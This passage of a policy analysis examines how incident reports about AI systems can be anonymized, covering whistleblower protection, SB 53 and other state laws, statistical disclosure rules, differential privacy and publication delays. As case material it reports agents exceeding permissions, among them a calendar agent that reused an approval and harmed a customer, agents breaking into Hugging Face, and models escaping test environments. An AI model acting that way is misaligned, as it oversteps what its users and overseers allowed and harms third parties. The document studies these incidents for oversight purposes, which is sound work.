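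> An AI agent with access to a business's calendar received a vague request to tidy it up. It cancelled about eight times as many appointments as it was allowed to change without asking, and a customer came to serious harm. Software that shortens long conversations had dropped the rule that the agent had to ask. Approvals did not expire, and the agent then reused one that the user had given for a single change.

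A cautious lawyer might prefer the heavy version:

> An AI agent took an action affecting many people without the approval it needed. One person was harmed.

| Version | Clues that remain | Lessons another developer could draw |
|---|---|---|
| Light | The tools' names, the email launch, the shutdown, the quoted request, the rota and the warning | All the technical causes, the value of watching a new permission closely after launch, and the cost of leaving a reported fault unfixed |
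| Medium | A calendar agent, software that shortens conversations, approvals that do not expire, serious harm to a customer | Check that safety rules survive when software shortens a conversation; tie each approval to one action; make approvals expire |
| Heavy | An agent harmed someone by acting on a large scale | Almost none |

A reader could identify the firm from the light version by searching for the tools' names. The heavy version could describe any firm that sells agents, but it resembles a railroad report that said only "I was speeding." The railroad's reviewers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that they could not understand the circumstances or devise a remedy from that report (*Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System*, 2022).

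The medium version keeps the technical causes but omits the organizational one, which is that an engineer had raised the problem and the firm had not acted on it. This may be the most important fact for a regulator.

### Why useful technical detail identifies the firm

An explanation of why a system failed has to describe how the developer built it, and developers build their systems differently. A design that many firms would share in a large industry may be used by only one frontier developer.

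According to the FAA, ASRS records left out the make and model of the aircraft until 1995. Since then, they have been able to include this detail at little risk to most airline pilots, because many airlines fly the same aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. Frontier developers, by contrast, mostly run models they built themselves, so a record that names the model usually identifies the firm too.

Still, some details are useful to other firms without identifying anyone. If all five firms' agents shorten long conversations, the fault in the fictional record is relevant to all of them and could have come from any of them. The name "MemoryFold" identifies the firm, and engineers elsewhere learn nothing from it. For each technical detail, an editor can ask how many firms it fits and whether an engineer at another firm would change anything after reading it.

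Details are difficult to anonymize when they concern a design that one firm has released and the others are about to copy. A warning is most useful to the other firms before they launch their own versions, but at that point any informed reader would recognize the first firm. The editor must either describe the fault so generally that the other firms may miss it, or accept that they will know whose it was.

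### Protecting the reporting employee

Hiding the firm's identity from the public does little to protect an employee who reported without the firm's knowledge, because the employer recognizes the incident and only needs to work out who disclosed it. Suppose 12 of a developer's 3,000 staff knew about the MemoryFold fault, and five of those 12 had opened the internal document that the report quotes. The employer could use access logs to narrow the anonymity set to five, then have a frontier model compare the report's style with those five people's emails.

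Employers have used similar methods. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns about AI companies, summarizes press reports from February 2026 about a search for leakers at OpenAI. According to the reports, which relied on an anonymous source, the company's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with internal communications to identify who had access to the leaked information.

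AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as AI safety concerns. It says the year's anonymous disclosures outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. This suggests many insiders prefer anonymity, but the figures don't measure how often insiders report or how often employers identify them. AIWI chose the cases, and most became public through the press, so the set probably omits insiders whose employers identified them before publication and those whom journalists ignored.

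The 16 cases also vary in subject and sources. They include delays to OpenAI's Stargate data-center project, and three had current or former government employees among their sources. The number of insiders per case ranged from one to more than 30. Having more insiders gives each of them some cover, because the employer cannot easily tell who supplied which fact.

An editor can take several precautions to hide an employee's identity that would be unnecessary for hiding a firm's. Rewriting the whole account in the receiving body's own words removes most of the employee's style. The editor should also ask the employee who else knew each fact, since an outsider cannot know that only three people attended a meeting. The editor should remove exact quotations from internal documents.

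If the firm has also filed a report, it can compare the published record with its own, and any extra fact must have come from somebody else. Suppose the firm leaves out the February warning, the engineer reports it, and the receiving body combines the two accounts, as NASA does when several people report one event. The firm would learn from the published record that one of the few people who knew about the warning had mentioned it. The receiving body could instead ask the firm a routine question, such as whether anyone had raised the fault before, and publish only what the firm answers.

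Asking the employee follow-up questions also carries risk. NASA told GAO that 73% of railroad reports over one year needed a follow-up call, and that 60% of those calls succeeded. Railroads said some workers do not answer because they do not recognize the number or worry about confidentiality. A body receiving AI incident reports could agree with the employee at first contact on a private channel that avoids company phones and accounts. It could also return an identification strip to the employee, as NASA does, so that they could later prove they had reported and the body would not need to keep their name.

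### What SB 53 gives covered employees

If the employer identifies the source, the employee has to rely on legal protection. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for it, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. This covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

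An employee who sues must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can award legal fees to employees who win. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who reported.

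The engineer in the fictional record would probably get none of this. Managing an agent's permissions may not count as managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and cancelled appointments at one clinic fall far short of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, which is how insiders disclosed in most of AIWI's cases. The narrow definition of a covered employee also weakens anonymity, because an employer that learns of such an employee's report can limit its search to staff who work on those risks.

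The public-records exemption for developers' reports also covers these employees' reports, according to Counsel Stack's text of the act. But when the Attorney General or Cal OES shares a report with another part of government, the act directs them to consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the employee's identity, and the section does not require them to remove the employee's name before sharing the report.

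### What the railroads add to the aviation comparison

ASRS receives far more reports than any AI scheme will. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, so a record dated only by month could have come from thousands of people. ASRS also doesn't accept reports of accidents, whereas most events that California's law covers involve death or injury.

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA runs for US railroads, more closely matches the employee's situation. A railroad joins by signing an agreement with the relevant unions and its regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). NASA removes identifying details from each report and sends it to a review team that includes the railroad's own managers, so the edited report has to protect the employee from readers who know the workplace well. The agreement also protects workers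 from discipline by their employer if they meet its conditions, whereas the aviation waiver covers only penalties from the FAA.

Only 23 railroads belonged to C3RS in August 2022, but they employed about 23% of eligible workers. GAO interviewed 14 railroads outside the program, which may not represent the rest. Ten already had internal reporting systems, and six objected to the program's limits on discipline. Five complained that information arrived too slowly, and five doubted that the program was confidential. One small freight railroad said it had so few employees and incidents that it would be difficult to keep a worker's identity secret.

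The regulator and NASA knew of no breach of confidentiality, but doubts about confidentiality may still have discouraged reports at small railroads. One participating short line had received a single report since joining in 2019. It thought that small railroads have fewer incidents, while another short line suspected that workers did not trust the protections. If a body receiving AI incident reports got few of them, it would be just as unsure why.

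Under public pressure, the largest freight railroads promised to join the federal close call reporting program (C3RS), but most are not listed as members. All seven said they would join after a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. Norfolk Southern began a pilot for about 1,000 workers in January 2024, USDOT (2024) announced, and Railway Age's *NS, ATDA Initiate C3RS Pilot Program* mentions another for dispatchers at BNSF. But FRA's *Participating Railroads*, updated in March 2026, lists just 22 members, and Norfolk Southern is the only one of the seven among them.

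Discipline was a point of disagreement. Fortune (2024) reported that the railroads wanted to be allowed to discipline workers who report the same violation more than once in five years, a rule they said aviation already had. The FAA's condition instead depends on whether the regulator has found the person in violation before, and earlier reports do not count against them. AI developers may make similar demands, which would give an engineer who fears dismissal less reason to report.

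For the smallest railroads, the regulator funded a shared review team run by a nonprofit, the Short Line Safety Institute. Its officials told GAO that a third party might ease concerns about confidentiality. AI developers could set up a similar team to review reports from all their employees. If the team did not reveal which company a report came from, each employer would have to consider other firms' staff as possible sources. The team's members would have to come from outside the developers so that managers at one firm would not read about faults at another.

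## Combining records into totals

A receiving body can aggregate records, publishing only totals or patterns across several of them instead of editing each one. Aggregation works well when each figure covers thousands of people or companies. When a figure covers only a handful of developers, a reader can often trace it back to a single firm, and the other firms included in it are best placed to do so.

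### What the state laws require

All three US states with incident-reporting laws for frontier developers call for aggregated information. California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. New York's law (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) use the same phrase.

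| State | First report due | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2027 | Cal OES | The Legislature and the Governor |
| New York | January 1, 2028 | The state office that receives incident reports | The Governor, legislative leaders and senior members of the technology committees |
| Illinois | January 1, 2029 | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, consulting the Attorney General | The General Assembly and the Governor |

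None of the three reporting sections sets a minimum number of firms or incidents for a total, or a test for whether the result is anonymous. Illinois's act defines 15 terms, but not "anonymized". All three laws bar the agencies from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. That would exclude a description of an unrepaired vulnerability. But a figure showing that one firm had most of the year's incidents reveals no trade secret, so only the undefined word "anonymized" would exclude it.

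California has not yet shown how it will combine incident records into totals. As of August 2026, the state's tracker entry for the report, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gave the first due date but showed no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on AI incidents. The reporting portal's web page explains how to submit reports but not how Cal OES will combine them. In November, Singer and colleagues listed how to handle incident information among the design choices California still had to make.

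In these schemes, a firm reports under its own name and the agency combines the reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), suggests that laws could also let companies anonymize and aggregate their own reports. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments would then get the information without punishing a company for looking for problems. They note that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose most attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A firm that tests its models thoroughly will also find more incidents than one that barely tests them, so a count under its own name would make it look worse.

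The article makes this suggestion in one sentence and does not say how it would work in practice. A total from one company still describes that company, so the firms would have to pool their figures through a trade association or another third party. The government would then struggle to check whether every firm had contributed, and could not question an unnamed firm. Arnold and Llerena list about a dozen questions that they want answered after a serious incident, such as how long the developer took to detect it and whether similar incidents had happened before.

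### Three rules for small groups

Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish, for example, the turnover of an industry with only a few companies. Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, set out guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office that covers three common rules. A longer reference is Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), a manual that the European Union helped to fund. The rules are:

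- **Minimum frequency:** a total is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, often three.
- **Dominance:** a total is unsafe if its *n* largest contributors supply more than *k* percent of it.
- **The p-percent rule:** a total is unsafe if the amount left after subtracting the two largest contributions is less than *p* percent of the largest.

Agencies often combine records into totals. Under a 1989 policy, the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service required at least three contributors to a total and withheld it if one contributor supplied 60% or more, unless that contributor gave written permission. An AI developer could also give such permission.

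Suppose an agency wants to announce that five developers had 24 incidents in a year. Firm A had 20, firm B had 3, firm C had 1, and firms D and E had none.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | A, B and C each had incidents | Passes |
| Largest contributor below 60% | 20 ÷ 24 = 83% | Fails |
| 10% rule | 24 − 20 − 3 = 1, and 10% of 20 is 2 | Fails |

The p-percent rule is based on how closely the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest contributor's figure. Firm B can subtract its own three incidents from the total of 24 and learn that the other four firms had 21. If B already suspects that A had nearly all of them, it can estimate A's figure as 21, which is only 5% too high because it includes firm C's one incident. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls a contributor in B's position an internal attacker, and notes that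 when a total has only two contributors, each can deduce the other's figure exactly.

Firm B does have to know which rival is the large one, because the total does not identify it. The rule assumes the worst case, that B knows. This seems reasonable for frontier developers, since press reports and the firms' own safety reports give B a good idea of which firms have had incidents.

The agency has to apply the minimum to the number of firms, because the purpose is to hide firms. Having 24 incident records does not satisfy a minimum of three. Statistical agencies generally treat counts of businesses as harmless because so much about a business is already public. An incident total is more like turnover, because each firm adds its own amount and the amounts can be very unequal. The agency also has to decide in advance whether a firm with no incidents counts as a contributor. If it does, the total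 of 24 passes even a five-contributor minimum, although two of the five firms had no incidents and so do not help hide the others.

Passing the 10% rule would not reassure firm A much either. If firm D had also had one incident, the total would be 25 and the remainder would be 2, which is just enough to pass. Firm B would then estimate A's figure at 22. An error of 10% may be enough to protect a company's turnover in business statistics, but an estimate of 22 would still reveal the damaging fact that A had around 20 incidents when its rivals had a few. At *p* = 50, the three smaller firms would need at least ten incidents between them before the agency could publish the total.

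A variant called the pq rule also accounts for what the second-largest contributor already knows about the smaller ones. Suppose the smaller firms had four incidents in all, and firm B could estimate that number to within one from published safety reports. B could then subtract its estimate and its own three incidents from the total to get within one of A's true figure. This total would pass the 10% rule but fail the pq rule.

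Collecting more reports makes the total safer only if the extra incidents are spread more evenly among the firms. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a recommendation to expand incident reporting, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. If a broader definition multiplied every firm's count by ten, the figures would be 200, 30, 10, 0 and 0. Firm A would still have 83% of the total, and the remainder of 10 would still be half of what the 10% rule requires.

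### The former antitrust safety zone

American antitrust regulators once used a stricter test. Competitors that share data on prices or wages can use it to collude, even if they share only averages. In policy statements on health care in 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" of surveys that they would not normally challenge, and companies in other industries came to rely on it too. The conditions were:

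- a third party ran the survey
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic
- no provider's data made up more than 25% of the statistic
- recipients could not identify any one provider's figures.

The regulators wanted to prevent collusion, which has little to do with a developer's reputation. But an incident-reporting agency must ask much the same question they did, which is whether a competitor could work out one firm's number from the total.

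With 24 incidents, the 25% limit allows each firm at most six, so firm A's 20 is too many. A total with only three non-zero contributors can never meet the limit, because at least one of them must have a third or more. Four firms can meet it only if their shares are equal, because if one had less than 25%, another would have more. A reader who knew that four firms' total of 24 had met the limit could therefore divide by four and learn that each firm had six incidents.

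With a fifth contributor, the shares can differ somewhat. Counts of 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 would pass, for example. But this test requires at least five contributors, so if an exchange has exactly five members and one leaves, it can no longer publish any total under the test.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. The department considered them too permissive about information sharing. Doha Mekki, then one of its senior officials, argued that machine learning and pricing algorithms had made older data more valuable to competitors. Developers can still use the numbers as a test of anonymity, but meeting them no longer assures developers that regulators will not challenge an exchange.

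### Adding random noise

Another approach is to publish a total that is deliberately a little wrong. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical standard for how wrong it has to be. It compares two versions of the data, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in the contribution under protection. A randomized method *M* of producing the published figure satisfies the standard if, for every set of possible results *S*,

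Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the contribution as without it. Suppose a rival knows every other firm's count and thinks there is a 20% chance that firm A had any incidents. If the standard protects all of A's incidents together, the published figure can raise that estimate to at most about 40%.

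The usual way to meet the standard is to add random noise to the total from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off symmetrically. The distribution's scale is the most the protected contribution could change the total, divided by ε. Its standard deviation is √2 (about 1.41) times the scale.

The agency must first decide whether to protect each firm or each incident. If a firm can have up to 20 incidents, protecting the whole firm at ε = 1 requires a noise scale of 20, compared with 1 for protecting a single incident.

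| What the noise protects | Standard deviation | Chance that the published figure is within 3 of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| All of one firm's incidents, up to 20 | 28 | 14% |
| One incident | 1.4 | 95% |

With firm-level protection, the typical error is larger than the total, so a legislator would learn almost nothing from the published figure. It would have a 15% chance of being negative and an equal chance of being more than twice the true total.

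With incident-level protection, the figure is accurate but firm A is exposed. Firm B can subtract its own three incidents and estimate the rest at about 21, give or take one or two. The guarantee applies to single incidents: adding or removing one can make any published result at most 2.7 times as likely. For 20 incidents, that limit rises to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. An agency could truthfully say that its report satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1 even though the report reveals to the whole industry which firm had the most incidents.

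Compromises do not help much here. The agency could count no more than five incidents from any firm, which would reduce the noise for firm-level protection to a standard deviation of 7. But the counts would become 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 9. That total would leave out 15 of the 24 incidents, and the noise would still be nearly as large as the total. Raising ε to 10 instead would reduce the noise to about 2.8, but then a result could be 22,000 times as likely with firm A's incidents as without them. The agency also has to choose the cap before looking at the data, since a cap set at 20 to match one firm's 20 incidents would reveal that firm's count.

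The method suits large groups. If 500 firms had the same average number of incidents as these five, the total would be 2,400, and the noise needed to protect a whole firm would throw it off by only about 1%. The amount of noise depends on the largest firm, not on the number of firms, so it distorts the total much more when there are only a few firms.

Publishing an extra figure, such as an exact average, can also undo the protection. If the agency adds noise to the total but reports that the five developers averaged 4.8 incidents each, anyone can multiply by five and get the true total, 24. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, a handbook chapter on tables of counts, has a section on the risk of publishing exact averages alongside noisy counts.

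### When there is only one incident to combine

These examples assume 24 incidents, but the states may have far fewer. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so all three states have the same high threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the final law lowered it only to more than 50. Arnold and Llerena object that if developers report only mass damage or loss of life, the government will mostly hear what it already knows. Such incidents are also very hard to anonymize, because news coverage would probably name the developer before the agency published its report.

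Most incidents made public so far fall below this bar. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or another incident involving OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

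California's first report may therefore have no incidents to combine, or only one. The number could be higher because Cal OES may review reports from the public, and the law encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models too. Several people could report the same event, so the agency would have to count incidents rather than reports.

A total of zero doesn't expose any firm, but readers could not tell whether there were no incidents, the definition was too narrow, or firms had failed to report. A total of one amounts to a single de-identified record, and any detail the agency adds, such as the kind of incident or whether it involved internal use, could help identify the firm.

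If the agency withholds small totals but publishes zeros, readers can infer from a missing figure that something happened. The agency could avoid this by deciding, before it receives any reports, to publish "fewer than five" for every total from zero to four. The law's wording seems to allow this. But the Legislature could not then tell a year with no critical incidents from one with four, which is a serious drawback for a law meant to reveal emerging dangers.

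An agency that must report every year by law cannot wait until there are more incidents. It could report a combined total for several years, but a reader could subtract the figures in earlier reports to recover the latest year's figure.

### Subtracting one report from another

Firm B's calculation is an example of differencing, which means working out a hidden figure by subtracting known figures from a published total, or one published total from another. Differencing does not require access to the agency's files, and it can work even if every total looks safe by itself.

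In the simplest case, readers can work out a withheld figure from the other figures in the same table. Suppose the agency divides the 24 incidents by cause and publishes 12 for reused approvals, 8 for lost safety instructions and 3 for other causes. It withholds the figure for evading the developer's monitoring because it is too small. The published figures add up to 23, so the missing figure is 1. To hide it, the agency has to withhold a second figure, a step known as secondary suppression. If it also withholds the 3, readers learn only that the two missing figures add up to 4.

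Some people who receive the totals may also have seen individual records, because Cal OES and the Attorney General can pass incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor. An official who had read firm A's 20 reports could subtract them from a total of 24 and learn that the rest of the industry had four. Corrections create a similar risk, because developers may amend their reports. If the agency raised a published total from 24 to 25 shortly after one firm announced that it had reopened an investigation, readers could probably guess which firm's incident it had added.

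From 2028, readers will also be able to compare reports from different states. California and New York will report on many of the same incidents at the same firms, and Illinois will join them by 2029. Linehan and Dineen treat such overlapping publications as linked tables, which an agency has to check together. But the three states have separate agencies, and each might check only its own tables.

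Because state laws differ, comparing the states' totals could expose a firm. Each state can designate a federal reporting rule that developers may follow instead of the state's own. New York still requires developers that do so to send the state office copies of their federal reports, but California and Illinois do not. Suppose only one developer takes the federal route, all the others report to both New York and California, and New York counts five incidents where California counts four. The extra incident belongs to that developer. Readers would need to know which firm had chosen the federal route, but in an industry this small, its competitors might well know. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law yet, so this risk may remain theoretical for a while.

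The reporting deadlines also differ. A developer has 72 hours to tell New York or Illinois once it has grounds to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but 15 days from discovery to tell California. A developer that discovers an incident on December 28 must report it to New York by December 31 but can wait until January 12 to tell California. If New York's office reviews the report at once, the incident could appear in its January report and in California's a year later. Anyone who compares the two reports could then date the incident to the last days of December, which could help identify the developer.

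Random noise solves this problem only if the states coordinate. If each of the three added its own firm-level noise to the same total of 24, a reader could average the published figures and reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 28 to 16. In differential privacy, three releases at ε = 1 can add up to a total privacy loss of ε = 3.

The agencies could instead agree on the same reporting period and fixed ranges without showing each other any confidential records. Checking for differences would require sharing those records. New York's law lets its office send incident reports to "other governmental entities", so it could probably share them with the other two agencies. California's and Illinois's laws mention the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, which may not include agencies in other states.

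### What totals can still say safely

The most useful findings often don't need a count. A developer who learns that another firm's agent reused an old approval can act on this without knowing whether it happened 4 times or 12. The agency can describe a common cause in general terms, as in the medium edit of the dental clinic record, and leave out how often it occurred and at which firms.

The agency should know how many firms reported the cause behind each finding. If three or more did, it can say that several developers had the problem. If only two did, each would recognize the other's problem in the report. A cause that only one firm reported can sometimes appear as advice, such as "make approvals expire", without saying that an incident prompted it. Even then, informed readers may guess the source if only one firm's product has approvals that never expire.

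When one firm dominates a total, a percentage based on that total can expose the firm and misrepresent the others. Suppose old approvals caused 15 of firm A's 20 incidents and none of the other firms' incidents. The agency could accurately report that 63% of all incidents had this cause, and readers would conclude that the whole industry had a problem that only one firm had.

Counting firms instead of incidents avoids this. Each firm adds zero or one to the count, however many incidents it had, so none can dominate. The noise needed to protect a whole firm at ε = 1 also falls from 28 to 1.4, although that is still a lot for a count that can only run from zero to five. Exact counts remain risky at the extremes, because "all five developers" identifies every firm, and from "one developer" the affected firm can infer that its rivals do not share its problem. A phrase such as "at least three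 of the five" is safer because it does not single out any firm, although it makes readers more suspicious of all of them.

Failures of safety controls suit this kind of count. Arnold and Llerena ask, for example, whether a company's own monitoring noticed the incident. Each developer can answer yes or no, and the agency can report that monitoring missed incidents at several firms. The time that developers took to detect a breach is harder to combine. A published maximum would reveal the detection time of a single incident at one firm. A median across all 24 incidents would mostly describe firm A, which supplied 20 of them. Broad categories, such as "within a day" and "later", reveal less.

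If firms A, B and C had all reported incidents with old approvals, and all three had found that their monitoring missed some of them, the agency could publish something like this:

> At least three developers reported incidents in which an agent reused an approval that a user had given for an earlier action. At each of these developers, automated monitoring missed at least one such incident. Developers should tie each approval to a single action, make it expire, and test whether their monitoring can detect its reuse.

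This hides which models are dangerous, which is a fair criticism, but it gives engineers at all five firms something to fix. It also leaves out the total of 24, so firm B can't subtract its own three to find the others' count.

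## Delaying publication

A receiving body can also delay publishing a record. The delay can separate the record from events that readers could match it with, and it lets more records accumulate so that each one stands out less. It also gives developers time to fix the fault, and it may reduce what the firm loses if readers identify it anyway. However, other developers may repeat the mistake before they hear about it.

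### How waiting protects a source

Removing the date from a record achieves little if the body publishes the record within days of the incident, because the publication date shows roughly when the incident happened. A fixed delay, such as exactly 90 days, has the same weakness because readers can count back from the publication date. Publishing in batches is safer. For example, the body could release all the records of incidents from January to March together at the end of June, so that readers learn only the quarter.

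In the earlier example about release dates, each rival had a one-in-three chance of a major release in a given ten days, and knowing that the source had a release in that period raised its probability from 20% to 43%. If the record shows only that the incident followed a major release at some point in the quarter, the clue fits almost every developer, because at the same rate each rival has a 97% chance of at least one release in 90 days. The source's probability then stays at about 20%. This works only if the editor also removes the other clues, because a status page that shows a shutdown on March 3 will probably still show it in June.

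Batches also need enough records. If five developers together have 24 incidents a year, occurring at random, a monthly batch has about a 41% chance of containing at most one record, compared with about 2% for a quarterly batch. But if one developer has 20 of the 24 incidents, about a third of six-record batches will contain only that developer's records.

When publication is delayed to allow for repairs, the length of the delay should depend on when the developer finishes them. But a repair can also help readers identify the developer. If a firm announces that its agent's approvals now expire, and a record about approvals that never expired appears the next day, readers will connect the two.

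Whether waiting saves the firm money depends on who else might reveal the incident. Suppose, for illustration, that being identified promptly costs a firm $3 million, being identified a year later costs $1.5 million because customers care less about old incidents, and being caught keeping quiet costs $6 million. If the firm expects readers to identify it eventually, waiting is cheaper only when the chance of being caught before it publishes is below one in three. A firm whose incident left traces on other people's computers should expect a high chance of being caught.

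### Different deadlines for different audiences

"Delay" can mean the time before affected people, the receiving body, other developers, or the public learn of an incident. These periods can differ widely, since a firm can tell the receiving body within hours while the public waits a year. Only delays in informing other developers or the public do much to protect anonymity, because a confidential report already names the firm to the receiving body.

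| Scheme | Affected parties | Receiving body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No deadline in the reporting rules | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly totals |
| OpenAI's framework | No fixed deadline reported | None, because OpenAI publishes its own reports | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| SAFE (draft) | As soon as possible; 72 hours for customers whose data may be exposed | 4 business days | Preliminary report in 30 days, where appropriate; update on repairs in 90 days |

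OpenAI set its targets for disclosing incidents in September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six incident reports. Cases that are ready for disclosure should become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, 2026). A slower track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it may have to withhold details because of security and legal obligations. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and an employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed but is overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

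OpenAI publishes these reports under its own name, so the framework is not meant to provide anonymity. But it can make it easier to identify the firms in unnamed records that others publish. If a receiving body released a de-identified account of an incident three months after OpenAI reported it, readers could match the two. And once a firm routinely publishes its incidents, an unnamed record that matches none of them will seem to come from another firm.

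### SAFE's terms on confidentiality and attribution

Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), companies would report incidents involving AI agents to a common body. Nvidia, Hugging Face and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation announced it on August 4 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, presents SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE's deadlines are not yet binding.

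Members would report unauthorized access to outside systems, breaches of confidential information and certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would have to report unintended events too, because the draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". SAFE would analyze the reports for recurring failures and recommend controls. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

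The first report to SAFE would be confidential, and *flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary by TinyFish, describes the findings SAFE would publish as de-identified. But each member would also be expected to publish its own preliminary account within 30 days. If a company did so under its own name, readers could try to match that account with SAFE's later findings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft's 30-day deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", so a member's anonymity could depend largely on how often it relied on these exceptions.

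Delaying publication would not protect members from lawsuits either. SAFE's supporters model it on NASA's aviation system, but Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbor, which would give legal protection to companies that disclose. Under the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Members would have to preserve prompts, tool calls and other evidence, and TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand this material in court.

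An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the Open Secure AI Alliance when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Even if they joined, the large membership would mainly help to hide the identities of companies that use agents. If a record described an unreleased frontier model, readers could rule out nearly all of the 120 or so members.

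### The Hugging Face breach as a timeline

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. Arnold and Llerena give the dates of the two disclosures. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software*, a blog post that cites OpenAI, describes the earlier steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
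| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 31 | Anthropic discloses attacks by its own models during evaluations |

For five days, the public knew about the victim and the attack but not whose models were involved. The attacker could have been a criminal using someone else's model, so the anonymity set was very large until OpenAI's disclosure reduced it to one.

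OpenAI published sooner than any of the schemes above would have required. If all their deadlines had run from July 20, SAFE's confidential report would have been due on July 24 and its public one on August 19. California's 15 days would have ended on August 4, if the law had covered the breach. OpenAI's own framework, which did not exist yet, would probably have put the case on the slower track because it involved a third party.

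Suppose OpenAI had instead reported confidentially on July 21 and a receiving body had published a de-identified record later. The last column assumes Anthropic would still have taken ten days to follow.

| Delay | Record published | What the delay would have protected | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual) | July 21 | Nothing | July 31 |
| One month | August 21 | OpenAI's name during the first weeks of press coverage; some time for repairs | August 31 |
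| Three months | October 21 | The same for longer, and the record could have appeared among others | October 31 |
| Until California's first yearly report | January 1, 2027 | OpenAI's name, possibly for good, if the report gave only a total | January 11, 2027, or never |

None of these delays would have hidden the event. Hugging Face had already published its account, so any later record of an AI developer's agents breaking into a model-sharing platform would have matched it immediately. If the record also mentioned an internal evaluation, readers could have ruled out criminals and narrowed the source to the handful of companies that test frontier models. Hugging Face, which was free to investigate and publish its findings, might have identified OpenAI before the delay ended.

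The ten-day assumption is uncertain. Hugging Face's own statement might have prompted other developers to check their systems, and a private warning from OpenAI could have reached them sooner than any publication. But a yearly total might not have been enough for them to know what to look for.

### What other developers found

Anthropic disclosed on July 31 that three of its models had attacked targets during tests. According to SiliconANGLE, a configuration error let the models reach the internet, and one attack spread to a real cybersecurity company's systems. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) counts four Anthropic incidents, and in all four the models had been told they had no internet access. Meta also disclosed unauthorized access by its systems.

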